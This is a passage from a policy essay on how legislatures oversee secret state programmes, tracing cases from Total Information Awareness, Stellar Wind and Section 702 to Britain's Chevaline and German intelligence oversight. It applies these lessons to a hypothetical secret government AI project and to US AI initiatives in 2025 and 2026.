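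But the same section exempted "processing, analysis, and collaboration tools for counterterrorism foreign intelligence", which the classified annex described and the intelligence budget would fund. Agencies could use these tools only in lawful military operations abroad, or in foreign intelligence work conducted wholly overseas or wholly against non-US citizens. Readers of the public law could not tell how much of Poindexter's programme the exception covered.

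Some of this was apparent at the time. Within days of TIA's termination, Secrecy News' *TIA Terminated, but NIMD Lives On* (2003) reported that a similar research programme had survived. The NSA's research arm had awarded $64 million in contracts for it a year earlier, and at least six of the contractors also worked for Poindexter.

### Basketball and Topsail

In National Journal's *TIA Lives On* (2006), the journalist Shane Harris reported that two of the most important Total Information Awareness projects had moved to the Advanced Research and Development Activity, a group at NSA headquarters, often under the same contracts. The prototype system was renamed "Basketball", and Genoa II became "Topsail". An executive at the prototype's contractor told subcontractors that a "new sponsor" had come forward. Another employee reminded staff to refer to Total Information Awareness as terminated.

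Some of Harris's evidence came from unnamed intelligence sources, but public documents supported it. The Pentagon's description of Basketball used exactly the same words as the 2002 contract for the prototype, and the announcement of a $3.7 million Topsail contract in October 2005 repeated the old account of Genoa II almost word for word. In a February 2006 article quoted by SourceWatch, Newsweek separately reported that the core of the programme had survived as Topsail. By then officials were cancelling Topsail for lack of funds.

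The move was probably legal, since Congress had written the exception and approved the annex. Wyden had led the campaign against the programme and sat on the Senate intelligence committee, yet in February 2006 he was still asking whether Poindexter's projects were "going on somewhere else". He may have known the answer and wanted officials to give it in public. The directors of national intelligence and the FBI said they did not know. General Michael Hayden, who had run the NSA when the projects moved there, asked to answer in closed session.

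The new managers kept the search tools but dropped some of the safeguards. Government Executive reported that they ended the multimillion-dollar effort on privacy protection and abandoned work on audit trails, which would have kept a permanent record of any misuse. Congress had meant to protect Americans' privacy, but one result of its vote was that a more secret agency took over the software without those protections. If Congress closed Quarry but made an exception for "analysis tools", the programme's new managers might likewise keep the model and drop the safety team.

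Auditors could look for a renamed project the way Harris did. New contracts tend to reuse old descriptions, suppliers and staff, so someone with access to classified contracts could search for matches. This would be less useful if a team copied a finished AI model onto another agency's computers, because that might not require a new contract.

### Who knew about Stellar Wind

While Poindexter was pitching his system to DARPA, the NSA was starting a more immediate programme, Stellar Wind. The fullest official account is the *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009), by the inspectors general of the Justice Department, the Defense Department, the CIA, the NSA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence.

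In October 2001 Bush authorised the NSA to intercept calls and emails into and out of the United States without a court order when there was reason to believe that one party belonged to al-Qaeda or a related group. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978 normally required an order from a secret court. The same authorisation covered other activities that stayed secret for longer, including the bulk collection of records of Americans' phone calls and internet messages. These records showed who had contacted whom and when, but not what they said.

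Bush renewed the programme about every 45 days. Each time, intelligence officials wrote a memo on the terrorist threat. Staff came to call these the "scary memos", and understood that if one identified a threat, Bush would probably renew the programme.

Only a few members of Congress learned about Stellar Wind early on. On 25 October 2001, Hayden and White House officials briefed the chair and senior minority member of each intelligence committee. The full Gang of Eight congressional leaders did not meet about the programme until March 2004. By the NSA's count, officals gave about 49 briefings to members and staff up to January 2007, but only 17 came before newspapers revealed the programme in December 2005.

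Jane Harman, a California Democrat, became one of the members of Congress briefed on the programme in January 2003. In an account reproduced in emptywheel's *Jane Harman v. Jello Jay* (2008), she recalled that she could not discuss it even with other members of her committee or its professional staff. Officials assured her that the programme was legal and that the most senior people in the Justice Department fully reviewed it every 45 to 60 days.

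The actual review was much weaker. Until May 2003 one Justice Department lawyer, John Yoo, wrote all the legal opinions on Stellar Wind, and his own supervisor did not know about the programme. John Ashcroft, the attorney general, approved the first authorisation on the day he learned of the programme. He later asked for access for his deputy and his chief of staff, but did not get it.

Yoo argued that FISA could not restrict the president's power to protect the country. He did not mention that the law allows 15 days of surveillance without a warrant after Congress declares war, which suggests that Congress meant FISA to apply in wartime. He also described some of the NSA's activities inaccurately. Other lawyers found these problems soon after they gained access in 2003.

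### The Rockefeller letter

On 17 July 2003, Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, attended another briefing and wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney by hand. CBS News' *Dems Say They Never OK'd Spy Plan* quotes him as writing that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse, these activities". He could not consult staff or a lawyer. He also wrote that the briefing had reminded him of Total Information Awareness, whose funding the Senate voted unanimously to block the next day.

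Rockefeller put a copy of the letter in a sealed envelope in the committee's secure offices. James Risen, one of the reporters who later exposed the programme, found no evidence that Cheney replied, according to a passage of his book *State of War* that EFF, a digital rights group, excerpted.

In the letter, Rockefeller describes being told a secret that he had no means to judge. He suspected that the NSA was doing something close to what the Senate was about to forbid. To find out, he needed an engineer to explain what the system collected and a lawyer to compare that with FISA. A senator briefed on Quarry in the same way would need at least as much help. For example, he might learn that the model had passed its safety tests but have nobody to ask whether the tests were hard.

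### The argument of March 2004

The first serious limits came from the executive branch. By early 2004 Jack Goldsmith and Patrick Philbin, two Justice Department lawyers, had concluded that parts of the programme had no legal basis. Later disclosures showed that the main dispute was over bulk internet records. James Comey, the deputy attorney general, agreed with Goldsmith and Philbin, and took over Ashcroft's duties when Ashcroft went into hospital on 4 March. Cheney warned Comey that refusing to approve the programme would put thousands of lives at risk.

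On 10 March Cheney and other officials called the eight congressional leaders to the White House but did not invite anyone from the Justice Department. Alberto Gonzales, the White House counsel, later said there was a consensus that the programme should continue. Rockefeller, Nancy Pelosi and Tom Daschle, the Senate minority leader, disputed this. That evening Gonzales and Bush's chief of staff went to the hospital to get Ashcroft's signature, but Ashcroft refused to sign.

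Bush renewed the programme without the department's approval. Comey and FBI director Robert Mueller prepared to resign, and several others considered it. A week later Bush decided to stop the activities that the lawyers could not support. That July, the secret court let the NSA resume collecting internet records under a different legal theory.

Goldsmith, Philbin and Comey succeeded where Rockefeller had failed because they could read the legal opinions, compare them with what the NSA was doing and threaten to resign. They did not need a vote in Congress, but only officials whom Bush wanted to keep had that kind of influence.

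### Did the members acquiesce?

Bush said in December 2005 that officials had briefed congressional leaders "more than a dozen times" (court exhibit hosted by EFF, 2007). Pat Roberts, the Republican chairman of the Senate intelligence committee, was "puzzled" by Rockefeller's letter and disputed that Rockefeller had shown such deep concern (The Washington Times, 2005). Hayden told the inspectors general that no member of Congress had ever suggested stopping the programme. Pelosi said she had objected at the 2004 meeting but did not deny that most of those present wanted to continue.

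If Rockefeller had believed in 2003 that the NSA was breaking the law, a private letter would have been a mild response. In 2004 he protested on the Senate floor about the Misty satellite, but not about the surveillance. Once the surveillance programme was public, he became a leading supporter of the bill that legalised much of it.

In a statement reproduced on the blog Progress Pond, Rockefeller answered that the administration had never given members a chance to approve or disapprove. The better reply is that the briefings left out the facts most likely to provoke an objection. Harman later wrote that in almost three years of briefings nobody told her the programme bypassed FISA. The day after the programme became public, she was free to phone a former CIA general counsel, who gave her the first hint of the legal problem.

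The members deserve some criticism for acquiescing, but they had received an incomplete account, under rules that made it very hard to discover what was missing. The Gang of Eight procedure did not clearly justify those rules, because it covers covert action and Stellar Wind was intelligence collection. Officials could have briefed the full committees, but Cheney refused Harman's request that they do so even after the programme was exposed.

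### From a leak to a law, 2005 to 2008

The New York Times published its first article on 16 December 2005, after holding the story for about a year at the administration's request. Arlen Specter, the Republican chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, soon came into conflict with his own party's White House. He complained in a letter to Cheney that the White House's position "denigrates the constitutional authority and responsibility of the Congress" (Senate Judiciary Committee, 2006).

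In August 2006 a federal judge in Detroit ruled the surveillance unconstitutional. An appeals court threw out the case in July 2007 because the plaintiffs could not prove that the NSA had spied on them, which the programme's secrecy made almost impossible. In January 2007, while the appeal was pending, the secret court agreed to supervise the interceptions, and Bush let his last authorisation expire on 1 February. Another judge of the same court then took a narrower view of what it could approve, and the administration asked Congress for a new law.

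Congress passed a temporary surveillance law in August 2007 and the FISA Amendments Act in July 2008. Section 702 of the act allows the NSA to collect the communications of foreigners abroad from companies in the United States. Each year a secret court approves the general procedures, but not the individual targets. According to the inspectors general, the act gave the government even broader power over international communications than President Bush had claimed for the interceptions he acknowledged. It also protected telephone companies from lawsuits over their past help with surveillance.

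The new law was a remarkable result for a scandal about illegal surveillance, but its supporters had a reasonable case. The House Intelligence Committee (2023) argued that Congress had never meant FISA to protect foreigners overseas, and that by 2008 many of them were using American internet services. The law also required court oversight and regular reports, which Bush's programme had lacked.

The 2008 act did produce the first thorough check, by ordering the inspectors general to investigate. They criticised the reliance on Yoo as "extraordinary and inappropriate". The NSA's inspector general found no evidence of deliberate misuse. But the programme had generally played only a limited part in the FBI's counterterrorism work, and the CIA had no procedure for measuring its usefulness. Hayden maintained that it had been extremely valuable. Secrecy was part of the problem, because the CIA had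 given access to many senior managers but too few of the analysts who could have used the information. Five years earlier, the eight leaders had no such assessment when they heard the claims about lives saved.

### Phone records, 2013 to 2015

The 2008 act did not deal with the bulk collection of Americans' phone records, which the secret court had approved in 2006 under the Patriot Act. The intelligence committees knew about the collection. In 2011 Wyden warned the Senate that Americans would be stunned and angry to learn how officials were interpreting the Patriot Act, but he could not say what the interpretation was. At a public hearing in March 2013 he asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered no, "not wittingly", which Wyden knew was wrong but could not correct.

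Three months later Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists a court order that required Verizon to hand over its customers' call records every day. In July a proposal to cut off funding for the collection failed in the House by 12 votes. In December two federal judges disagreed about whether the collection was legal. In May 2015 an appeals court held that the Patriot Act had never authorised it. The government argued that Congress had approved the programme by renewing the act, but the court answered that Congress could not approve something many of its members did not know about.

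Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act the next month, and bulk collection of phone records ended in November 2015. Under the system that replaced it, phone companies kept the records, and the NSA needed a court's approval to search them for particular numbers. The NSA later gave up that system.

### The law in 2026

Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026. Congress had always renewed it for limited periods, but this time members could not agree. The House had passed a renewal in April by 235 to 191, but the Senate declined to take it up, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. On 11 June the House rejected a short extension. Many members want the FBI to get a warrant before it searches the collected data for Americans' messages. Democrats also objected to President Trump's choice of an acting director of national intelligence.

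The surveillance has continued despite the law's lapse. The secret court approved another year of it in March 2026, and orders already in force outlast the law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, reports that the approval ends on 17 March 2027. After that, the government would generally need a separate court order for each target. In November, Jay Clayton, the new director of national intelligence, testified that the lapse had not substantially reduced collection.

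Senior Democrats on the intelligence committees want to renew the law before the new Congress meets in January, while Wyden opposes renewal without major reforms. Supporters have considered adding the renewal to the annual defence bill, but Jewish Insider's *So much to do, so little time* (2026) reported in early December that the defence bill was in trouble.

To stop a permanent programme, opponents need a majority in both chambers and usually enough votes to override a veto. If the law behind it has an expiry date, supporters need the majority instead, to renew it. Congress could give Quarry's authority an expiry date too, but it should not copy the rule that lets old orders continue after the law expires, because nine extra months might be long enough to finish a model.

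An expiry date also works better if members know what they are renewing. The March ruling criticised search filters that let FBI analysts reach Americans' messages without the required approval and records. Officials missed the 13 September legal deadline to publish the ruling or a summary, and two senators accused them of hiding it until the renewal vote, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*.

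A week before the lapse, the Republican chairs of the Senate intelligence and judiciary committees asked the administration to draft, if necessary, an executive order authorising surveillance to fill the gap. Some overseers were therefore inviting the president to work around their own chamber's failure to legislate, and the surveillance would have rested on a presidential order, as it did in 2001.

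### Oversight or leaks?

| Activity | What happened to it | What prompted the change |
|---|---|---|
| Poindexter's office at DARPA | Congress closed it in 2003 | Press criticism of a programme that was already public |
| His main search tools | Congress allowed secret funding, and they moved under new names | Private negotiation over the classified annex |
| Interception without warrants | The secret court took it over in 2007, and Congress legalised a broader version | The 2005 leak |
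| Bulk internet records | Bush stopped it in 2004, the secret court revived it, and the NSA ended it in 2011 | Justice Department lawyers, then private questions from senators |
| Bulk phone records | The secret court approved it in 2006, and Congress ended it in 2015 | The 2013 leak |

Private oversight deserves some credit for the end of the internet programme. Wyden and Mark Udall, a Colorado Democrat, knew enough about the programme to ask for proof that it worked. They said they had spent much of 2011 pressing officials for evidence, and that officials could not supply any. Officials gave operational reasons for ending the programme, so the senators' exact influence is uncertain.

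Congress changed the law on the other hidden programmes only after leaks. The leaks mattered because they informed people outside the small circle who already knew, including other members of Congress, voters, judges and companies worried about their customers. Congress had the same powers in 2012 as in 2015, and its intelligence committees had much of the same information. But leaks did not guarantee restraint. The first led mainly to legalisation, and the second led to the end of one programme while Section 702 continued.

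Leaks are a poor substitute for oversight. Their timing depends on when a source loses patience and when an editor agrees to publish, and the first leak was published four years after the programme began. Leaks can also expose far more than the public needs, as Snowden's critics complained. Snowden went to Russia to avoid prosecution, which few employees would be willing to do, and lawful whistleblower channels did not make the phone programme public.

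An AI race would make leaks more dangerous. Officials told Harman that terrorists would change how they communicated if they learned of the NSA's methods. If an engineer leaked Quarry's existence to alert Congress, the rival state would find out at the same time and could respond before Congress held its first hearing.

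## Britain's Chevaline warhead and parliamentary committees today

Americans elect their president and Congress separately, so the two can disagree for years. In Britain the prime minister normally leads the party with the most seats in the House of Commons, and the other ministers sit in Parliament too. Ministers control most of the Commons' timetable, and only they can ask it for money. Members of Parliament (MPs) may refuse, but they last did so in 1919, when they declined to pay for a second bathroom for the Lord Chancellor. A British committee that wants to stop a secret programme therefore has to persuade MPs to defeat their own leaders. It can embarrass ministers more easily than it can overrule them, but it can do neither unless it knows that the programme exists.

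For most of the 1970s, MPs did not know that ministers were spending hundreds of millions of pounds on a nuclear weapons project called Chevaline.

### A billion pounds to reach Moscow

Britain kept its main nuclear force on four submarines armed with American-made Polaris missiles. In January 1969 British intelligence reported that Soviet engineers were building a defence around Moscow that could stop some of these missiles. British planners wanted to be able to hit Moscow even without American help, so Britain developed Chevaline, a new front end for each missile. It had toughened warheads and a carrier that manoeuvred in space and released decoys to give the defenders too many targets.

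Some insiders had doubts from the start. In December 1967 the Treasury urged ministers to give up nuclear weapons, arguing that the country had better uses for the money. The following July Lord Rothschild, dissenting from an official inquiry, warned that improving Polaris would bring "additional open-ended expenditure". The British Academy's *Chronology* records both objections, which critics in Parliament could have used if they had heard them.

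Rothschild was right about the cost. Ministers approved the project in 1972 at £175 million over five years. According to The National Archives' *Operational Selection Policy OSP11 Nuclear Weapons Policy 1967-1998* (2005), the estimate was £250 million in 1974 and £400 million in 1975, when the Treasury insisted on a review and ministers decided to carry on. By 1977 it was £810 million, and the final figure was about £1,000 million. Inflation explains a lot of the rise, but at 1972 prices the final cost was still £530 million, three times the first estimate.

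Very few people made these decisions. Stoddart (2003), in *Britain and the chevaline project*, writes that four governments kept the secret even from many of their own Cabinet members. In 1974 the Labour prime minister, Harold Wilson, settled the matter with four senior colleagues. That November he told the full Cabinet that the improvements were "relatively cheap" and would not involve a new generation of missiles. A month earlier Labour had won an election on a manifesto that renounced any new generation of strategic nuclear weapons.

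Officials had a good reason to hide the design, since decoys are useless once the other side can recognise them. But domestic politics probably mattered as much. Stoddart (2010), in *The British Labour Government and the development of Chevaline, 1974–79*, mentions a suggestion that before 1970 the Cabinet Office had forbidden government aircraft researchers to talk to left-wing ministers such as Tony Benn and Barbara Castle. He also notes that the defence secretary's 1975 review left out Poseidon, a newer American missile that the Navy wanted, because buying it would have been awkward for a party with a strong anti-nuclear wing. Some of Chevaline's engineers later conceded that it was neither the best option nor, in hindsight, the cheapest.

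Ministers might well have won an open vote, because the Conservatives had approved the project when in office. But Labour's leaders would have needed Conservative votes to defeat part of their own party, so the secrecy protected them from their supporters at least as much as it protected the project from Parliament.

### What Parliament learned in 1980

The Conservatives returned to power in 1979, and on 24 January 1980 their defence secretary, Francis Pym, told the Commons the project's name, purpose and total cost. He opened by calling this the House's first debate on nuclear weapons for 15 years, according to Hansard (1980), the official record of debates. The Belfer Center's *Secrecy Public Relations and British Nuclear Debate* describes how Chapman Pincher, a reporter with senior sources in government, had already been publishing nuclear secrets regularly in the 1970s.

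Pym said that development was nearly complete, so MPs had little left to decide. A week later he refused to give yearly spending figures because they would reveal the timetable, but he said that spending was past its peak (Hansard (1980)). In May another minister told the House of Lords that the money came under Vote 2 of the defence estimates, one of the large headings that Parliament approves each year (Hansard (1980)). Like the American legislators who paid for the atomic bomb as "expediting production", MPs had approved the money without knowing what it was for. In January 1982 a defence minister still could not tell the Lords when Parliament had first heard of Chevaline (Hansard (1982)).

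Nothing suggests that the project changed Soviet behaviour. Pym told the Commons that deterrence was "primarily about what the other side thinks", and that the Soviet Union had continued to improve its missile defences.

### The Public Accounts Committee's complaint

The Public Accounts Committee, which examines whether departments have spent public money properly, published a highly critical report on Chevaline in 1982. The committee objected that nobody had told Parliament about such a large expense, and it criticised the project's financial controls. It took no position on whether Britain needed the weapon. Robert Sheldon, who later became the committee's chairman, said in a debate recorded in Hansard (1984) that the project was running five years late and that Parliament had been unable to hold anyone to account for it. He called this "unsatisfactory and unacceptable".

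Sheldon explained that the committee looks for a clear objective, progress checks early enough to correct mistakes, and a final comparison of the result with the plan. With Chevaline, only the final comparison was still possible.

The Ministry of Defence then agreed to report expensive secret projects to the committee in a confidential annual statement. Sheldon gave the threshold as £100 million over a project's life, but the committee later put it at £250 million. A memorandum attached to the 1982 report made an exception for cases in which the national interest would prevent disclosure even to the committee. George Younger, then defence secretary, said he understood that the government's chief auditor would consult the committee's chairman if the statement omitted a large project on which the auditor would normally have reported (Hansard, 1987).

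Younger was answering questions during a row over Zircon, a secret satellite meant to intercept Soviet signals. The journalist Duncan Campbell had made a BBC film about it, which claimed that ministers had hidden the satellite's cost from Parliament. The government obtained a court order to stop him showing the film. When several MPs booked a room in Parliament to watch it, the attorney general asked a judge to stop them too. The judge refused, saying that the Commons should regulate its own affairs, but the Speaker banned the screening. In the debate that followed (Hansard, 1987), Dale Campbell-Savours, a Labour member of the Public Accounts Committee, said he had offered its chairman a transcript because members needed it for their work. He was relying on a television script five years after the promise to report secret projects. Ministers cancelled the satellite that year because of its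 cost.

### The Intelligence and Security Committee

Parliament had no committee for intelligence until 1994. The Justice and Security Act 2013 gave the present Intelligence and Security Committee stronger powers. It has nine members from both Houses, none of them ministers. Only the prime minister can nominate members, after consulting the leader of the opposition, and Parliament then votes on the names. The members choose their own chair. In 2020 they picked Julian Lewis over Chris Grayling, the government's favourite, and the Conservatives expelled Lewis from their parliamentary party.

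The committee may examine the spending, administration, policy and operations of the domestic security service (MI5), the foreign intelligence service (MI6) and GCHQ, which intercepts communications. A separate agreement with the government adds some other bodies, including the Ministry of Defence's intelligence branch. The agencies must answer the committee's requests or say that a minister has refused. Unlike American law, which requires that congressional committees be kept "fully and currently informed", the Act imposes no such duty, so members need to know what to ask about.

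Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee mostly cannot examine current operations. It can look into an operation if it and the prime minister agree that the operation is over and of significant national interest, if the prime minister asks it to, or if the agencies volunteer the information. The prime minister can also remove sensitive passages from the committee's reports and influence when they are published. Boris Johnson received its report on Russia in October 2019, before a general election, but Parliament did not see it until July 2020.

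Members of the Intelligence and Security Committee have complained that ministers were moving security work into departments outside the committee's remit, and that no prime minister had met them since 2014. In May 2025 the chair, Lord Beamish, warned that the committee might have to stop work for lack of staff. He blamed the Cabinet Office, which employed the committee's staff even though the committee oversees part of that department. He wanted the staff moved somewhere independent.

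### Between two committees

A secret military project can fall outside the Intelligence and Security Committee's remit and still be too secret for the Commons Defence Committee, which has no right to see classified files. The Public Accounts Committee's *Scrutiny of sound financial practice across Government* (2024) identified two large areas where this happens: the nuclear programme, with a forecast cost of £99.5 billion over ten years, and the special forces, with more than £1.1 billion of planned equipment support. The Ministry of Defence had refused to give the Defence Committee more information about special forces spending, although the equivalent American command publishes information and testifies to Congress.

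The report also criticised private briefings to one or two MPs, who cannot take advice on what they hear, as Senator Jay Rockefeller could not with Stellar Wind. The committee recommended that a new select committee for sensitive spending, helped by the National Audit Office, be set up before the 2024 election, but this did not happen. UK Defence Journal's *MPs press for scrutiny of rising nuclear spending* reports that the Public Accounts Committee was still asking for a new mechanism after examining the 2024-25 accounts, by which time nuclear spending had reached £10.9 billion a year.

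The government can still keep a large expense secret. In February 2022 a Ministry of Defence data breach exposed the details of many thousands of people, and the ministry later set up a secret scheme to bring some of them from Afghanistan to Britain. A court order prevented anyone from reporting the breach, or the order itself, until July 2025. At a hearing that September the Public Accounts Committee (2025) put the estimated cost at about £850 million and said the ministry could not be certain how much it had spent. This was much less than Chevaline cost at 2025 prices, but it still escaped normal scrutiny for years. The government argued that publicity could have got people killed, which is a stronger reason for secrecy than the embarrassment of a divided party.

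### Germany's control panel

Germany also has a parliamentary system, and its chancellor normally has a majority in the Bundestag, the elected chamber. But German law gives the Parliamentary Control Panel, which oversees the three federal intelligence services, broader rights than its British counterpart has.

| | Intelligence and Security Committee | Parliamentary Control Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing members | Prime minister nominates, Parliament approves | Bundestag elects, and each candidate needs a majority of all its members |
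| Being told | Agencies answer requests | Government must also report events of special importance without being asked |
| Files | Members can request them, but a minister can refuse | Members can demand files, enter agency offices and question staff, though the government can refuse on limited grounds |
| Staff | A small office, run by the Cabinet Office as of 2025 | A permanent commissioner, who investigates for the panel, and Bundestag staff |
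| Money | Can examine spending but not block it | Advises a separate confidential committee, which approves the agencies' secret budgets |

The German rules were partly a response to a failure of oversight. In 2015 the panel learned that the foreign intelligence service, the BND, had spied on friendly governments for years. Members already had the right to see files, but they had not known which ones to request. The next year the Bundestag created the post of permanent commissioner so that someone could investigate full time.

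The governing parties still strongly influence the panel. In June 2025 the candidates of two opposition parties, the AfD and the Left, failed to win enough votes for a seat. The panel also needs a two-thirds majority to comment publicly on a specific secret matter or to take a dispute with the government to the constitutional court. Opposition members who read a worrying file may therefore be unable to do much about it.

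### Who would hear about a British or German Quarry?

Suppose Quarry, the imaginary AI programme, were British. No law would require anyone to notify Parliament and wait 30 days before starting.

If GCHQ ran the project, the Intelligence and Security Committee could ask about its cost and purpose. Training a model is arguably not an intelligence operation, so the limit on examining current operations might not apply, but a minister could still withhold the details. If the Ministry of Defence ran it outside its intelligence branch, that committee would have no right to hear about it. The Public Accounts Committee might find it in the confidential statement, or only its chair might hear about it. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which houses the government's AI Security Institute, could also run the project. The department answers to a Commons science committee that works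 mostly in public.

Germany's parliamentary control panel should hear about a BND project if the government considers it especially important, and the confidential budget committee would have to approve the money. The Bundestag's defence and budget committees would oversee a project run by the armed forces. By long-standing practice, the budget committee must approve military contracts worth more than €25 million before officials sign them. A data centre for training an advanced model would cost far more, although officials could try to split the work into smaller contracts or rent computing power from a company.

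These committees have treated AI mainly as a tool that government should use better. In January 2025 the British Defence Committee criticised the gap between the ministry's ambitions for AI and its progress, and in March the Public Accounts Committee warned that old computer systems and poor data were holding back AI in government. The Intelligence and Security Committee's major report that year was about Iran. At the German panel's public hearing in October, the heads of the intelligence services talked mostly about Russia.

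## The US government's AI programmes in 2025 and 2026

As of early December 2026, there is no public evidence that the United States has a secret state project to build superintelligence. The government is buying AI quickly, testing private companies' models and asking for an enormous amount of computing power, but it has announced most of this itself. Its published orders suggest that officials want early access to the strongest models, which they expect companies to build.

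This is only mildly reassuring, because a waived special access programme would not appear in a public order or budget, and neither would a private understanding with a company that pays for its own research. Still, the known programmes are a fair guide to how much Congress would hear about a project like Quarry. The White House has asked Congress for a lot of money for AI but has set policy mostly by presidential order, without a vote.

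### The "Manhattan Project" proposal and the Genesis Mission

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan panel that advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work, but the commission defined it as systems that would beat the sharpest human minds at every task, which is close to superintelligence. It wanted Congress to let the executive branch sign multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Pentagon to give the project's supplies top priority.

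The name "Manhattan Project" is a little misleading for the AI programme the commission proposed. The War Department hid the atomic bomb's cost from nearly all of Congress in the 1940s, while the commission wanted Congress to set up and fund the AI programme. Members would therefore have known about it from the start, but they might have had less control later, because multi-year contracts are harder to cancel than annual ones. Congress has not adopted the proposal.

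On 24 November 2025, President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order and compared its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. The Department of Energy, which owns the nuclear weapons laboratories, runs it. The department plans to connect its supercomputers and scientific data in one system, train AI models on the data, and use AI agents to test hypotheses and automate experiments. The declared aim is to speed up research in fields such as fusion and new materials.

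The department advertises Genesis and has recruited companies as partners, so it is not a hidden attempt at superintelligence. But it gives the government several things Quarry would need, including its own computers, data that companies do not have, and software that automates research. The order requires the energy secretary to report on progress to the president each year. Congress receives no matching report, so members have to rely on the department's budget requests and ordinary hearings.

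### Early access to companies' models

In June 2026 the White House issued two directives that Lackey (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*, ranked among the most ambitious on AI in American history. Trump signed the first, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave officials 60 days to set up a classified test and a voluntary scheme for access.

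The test measures how capable AI models are at cyber operations. The NSA's director decides, in consultation with other officials, which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". Under the voluntary scheme, a developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order creates no compulsory licence, and it states that nothing in this part should be read as authorising one.

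The text does not mention Congress. Officials may share their assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a company could learn how its model scored before members of Congress did. The intelligence committees can ask the NSA for the scores, but they would need to know which models to ask about. In August the NSA's deputy director said that the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

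The scheme has two weaknesses as a way of spotting superintelligence. It tests for skill at cyber operations, but a model could be dangerous mainly because it was good at something else, such as designing its own successor. The 30-day period is also counted back from a planned release date, which a company would not have if it kept its best model for internal research.

The second directive, a national security memorandum, ordered the FBI and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to build "deep, proactive" relationships with leading AI companies (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump memo pushes national-security agencies to move faster on AI*). It also told intelligence agencies to buy AI faster. ExecutiveBiz's *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* reports that, as a result, the NSA is creating an AI mission centre, which should be fully working in January 2027, and the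 CIA has opened an Office of Corporate Partnerships, which has already dealt with Amazon, Google, Dell and SpaceX. CIA director John Ratcliffe explained the hurry by saying, "We simply can't afford to wait for a risk-free approach".

A president can issue a memorandum without a vote in Congress. An agency's relationship with a company is hard to oversee because it may begin with a few meetings and a shared test, long before there is a contract or a named programme that officials would have to report. The agency's lawyers could reasonably doubt that a series of conversations with Google is an intelligence activity significant enough to report.

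### The "Super Intelligence" order, task force and office

On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official letters, websites, reports and job titles. The same day, the White House announced a voluntary accord with AI companies. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with the industry instead of regulating it.

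The new name does not change the law, because statutes that refer to artificial intelligence keep their wording until Congress amends them. But it could make oversight slightly harder. A committee aide who finds "super intelligence" in a budget document now has to work out whether it means a system for drafting letters or something far more powerful. If a real superintelligence project existed, officials could describe it accurately in a public document and few readers would notice.

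On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, a committee of officials. It will not operate as a research laboratory, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the group, and other members include Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

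The force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, which puts the deadline around 1 February 2027 if counted from the announcement. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, its charter proposes studying whether AI laboratories should have to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to get round their models' safeguards. Such a requirement would be a significant new duty for private companies. But Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the force will let industry lead in managing risks and will look for improvements that need no new legal powers. Clayton told the Journal that "the risk of not being first is high".

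Congress did not create the force and, according to published accounts, has no right to its report. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, complained that it had no lasting strategy authorised by Congress. The force's leader, Clayton, also runs the intelligence agencies and has to deal with the intelligence committees regularly, so legislators can ask him about the force whenever he testifies, though he may answer that advice to the president is confidential.

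The Pentagon has also renamed its main AI office from the Chief Digital and AI Office to the Super Intelligence Office, and the office has removed information from its website, as Vincent (2026) reported in late November in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*. The leadership page used to list more of the office's senior staff but now names only the head, Cameron Stanley, and his deputy. Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who runs the Maven Smart System, the military's main AI platform for command and battlefield information. An anonymous source said that the previous director had left the post and that several other senior jobs were empty.

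None of this shows that the office has a secret project, since new managers often redesign websites and an office with vacancies has fewer names to list. The defence committees can still demand an organisation chart, so the loss matters more to other members of Congress, reporters and outside experts, who used the public pages to work out which official was responsible for what. In the Misty case, Senator Rockefeller struggled because colleagues outside his committee had no facts of their own. Fewer public facts about military AI would put members outside the defence committees in a similar position.

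### What Congress was asked to pay for

The administration's largest known request, which is public, is for $46 billion in 2027 for AI infrastructure that the government would own, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. That is more than the entire Manhattan Project, which cost $2.2 billion, or roughly $40 billion in today's money. The request is also the strongest sign that the government may want to do more than rent other people's models. With that much computing power, it could train very large models of its own, although it could also use the machines to run existing models for millions of staff.

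The administration requested the $46 billion through a $350 billion budget reconciliation package rather than the usual appropriations process. Reconciliation lets the Senate pass certain spending by a simple majority. The Pentagon argued that this would give it more flexibility for large, one-off investments. The House Appropriations Committee called the strategy "risky and uncoordinated", partly because different committees control reconciliation and work to a different timetable. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) explains that the armed services committees, not the appropriators, would have the main say over the package.

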